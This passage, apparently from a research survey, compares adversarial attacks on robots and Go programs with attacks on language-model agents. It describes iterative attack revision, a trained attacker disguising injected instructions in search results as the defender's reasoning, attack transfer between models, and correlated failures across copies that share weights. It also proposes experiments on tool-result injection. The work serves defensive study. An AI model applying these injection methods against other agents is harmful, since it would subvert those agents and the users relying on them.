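Attackers can use extra computing power too. Wallace and colleagues gave a language model a fixed number of trial attacks on a defender, and compared making independent attempts with revising the attack after seeing each result. More trials helped in both cases, but revising worked better, especially when the model had many trials.

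The same team's trained attacker, GPT-Red, also disguised instructions in a search result as the defender's own reasoning. GPT-5.6 resisted direct versions of this attack far better than GPT-5.1 did, but the two models may also differ in size, general training and reasoning, so the improvement doesn't show how much adversarial training contributed. To measure that, outside researchers would need a series of models that differ in only one respect, which companies seldom release.

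### Which findings carry over

Some results apply to both small continuous tasks and large deployed models because their proofs don't depend on continuous motion or the number of inputs. Others are supported by similar experiments in both settings, and a few haven't been tested in language models yet.

| Finding | Evidence in small tasks or games | Evidence in language models | What carries over |
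|---|---|---|---|
| A frozen defender leaves the adversary with a one-player problem | Proof, and attacks on robots and Go programs | The same proof, if the agent's surroundings also stay fixed | The theorem |
| A failed attack doesn't limit what a better attacker could do | Proof, and later attacks in Go | The same proof, and later attacks on 12 defences | The theorem |
| Defences that stop known attacks fail against new ones | Robots and Go | The same 12 defences | A pattern |
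| Varied opponents make training more useful | Robots in several tasks | An attacker with a single defender settled on a narrow class of attacks | A pattern |
| More computing per decision makes attacks less successful | Go | Early reasoning models | A pattern, with exceptions |
| A defender should hide its goal until a calculated time | The homing game and football | None | An analogy |
| More inputs bring mistakes closer | Spheres and photographs | None with controlled dimension | An analogy |

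The theorem about frozen defenders guarantees that the adversary can treat its task as ordinary reinforcement learning, but not that it will learn quickly. If its attacks almost never succeed, it has almost nothing to learn from, which is what happened to the attacker in chess.

A shared pattern may have different causes in the two settings. Tseng's team blame self-play for the flaws in Go programs, while Wallace's team point to the limited number of attacks that developers use to train language models. A remedy that works in one setting may therefore fail in the other. Some patterns don't carry over at all. For example, seeing a network's activations sped up attackers tenfold in simulated football but gave them no lasting advantage against GPT-2.

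The analogies can still suggest experiments. For instance, an agent that negotiates a price on a user's behalf has a private limit and several rounds in which to reveal or hide it. Researchers could calculate the best time to reveal the limit in a simplified negotiation with two possible limits, then check whether a language model gains anything by using that timing.

### One set of weights, many copies

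A deployed language model may run as thousands of agents at once, whereas a laboratory robot is usually a single policy in a single simulator. Because the agents all have the same weights, an attack that works on one may work on all the others.

Suppose an attack works on one model in a hundred, and 10,000 agents face it. If each agent had independently trained weights, about 100 would fail, give or take 10. If they all share one set of weights and act deterministically, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do. The expected number of failures is 100 in both cases, but sharing weights makes it far more likely that every agent fails at once.

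Copies with the same weights can still use different random draws. If the model is vulnerable but the attack works on only half the draws, about 5,000 agents fail instead of all 10,000. An attacker who needs one particular agent to fail then has an even chance, though one who needs only some agent to fail is still almost certain to succeed. A developer could get more variety by giving different copies different filters or tools, but would then have to test every combination.

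Using several models doesn't make their failures independent, because an attack developed against one can work on others. Lim and Soh's adversaries transferred between robots, and the attack on KataGo also worked on other Go programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt. These programs probably had similar designs and training, but even Tseng's transformer, which had a different design, lost a few games to the original attacker. GPT-Red also found working attacks on models it hadn't trained against and on an AI-powered vending machine outside the laboratory.

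Shared weights give the defender one advantage. If an attack is detected on any copy, the developer can block it on all of them and replace every copy with one retrained model. This works best when the provider runs the model itself, because people who have downloaded the weights each have to install the update.

### An experiment that varies only dimension

None of the robot experiments varied how many numbers the adversary controlled while keeping the body, the rules and the adversary's information the same. Researchers could do this by adding a panel of lamps to the ant version of sumo.

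The adversary carries $d$ lamps that the defender can see but that have no physical effect. In ordinary play, the lamps carry two numbers that hint at the adversary's next push, so the defender has a reason to watch them. The researchers train defenders with 2, 8, 32 and 128 lamps, in two versions:

- **Two free numbers.** A fixed formula spreads two numbers over all the lamps, and the adversary can choose only those two.
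- **All lamps free.** The adversary sets each lamp separately.

In every version, the adversary sees the same positions and results, plays the same number of games and uses the same amount of computation. The total strength of the lamp signal stays constant, because otherwise more lamps would mean a stronger signal. The researchers should also choose defenders that win equally often against ordinary opponents.

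If the number of inputs matters in itself, adding lamps should make attacks easier in both versions. If the adversary's freedom matters, adding lamps should make attacks easier only when the adversary controls every lamp. Another group of defenders should train with lamps that show many random patterns. If extra lamps no longer help the attacker against this group, narrow training was the more likely cause. The researchers should also hide the lamps from each defender in some games to measure how much of the adversary's success depended on the defender seeing them.

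The experiment needs many separately trained defenders. Gleave's results against three humanoid wrestlers had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. With that much variation, detecting a 20-point difference four times out of five would take about 19 defenders at each number of lamps. Playing more games against the same three wouldn't help much, because most of the variation is between defenders.

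A matching experiment could give a language-model agent a tool result that is always 10,000 tokens long. The attacker would write 10, 100, 1,000 or all of those tokens, and ordinary text would fill the rest. In each case, the attacker would get the same number of attempts and learn only whether each one succeeded. A perfect attacker can't do worse with more tokens, since it could fill the extra space with ordinary text. So if success fell as the attacker's share grew, that would mean successful attacks had become harder to find, even though the agent was no safer.
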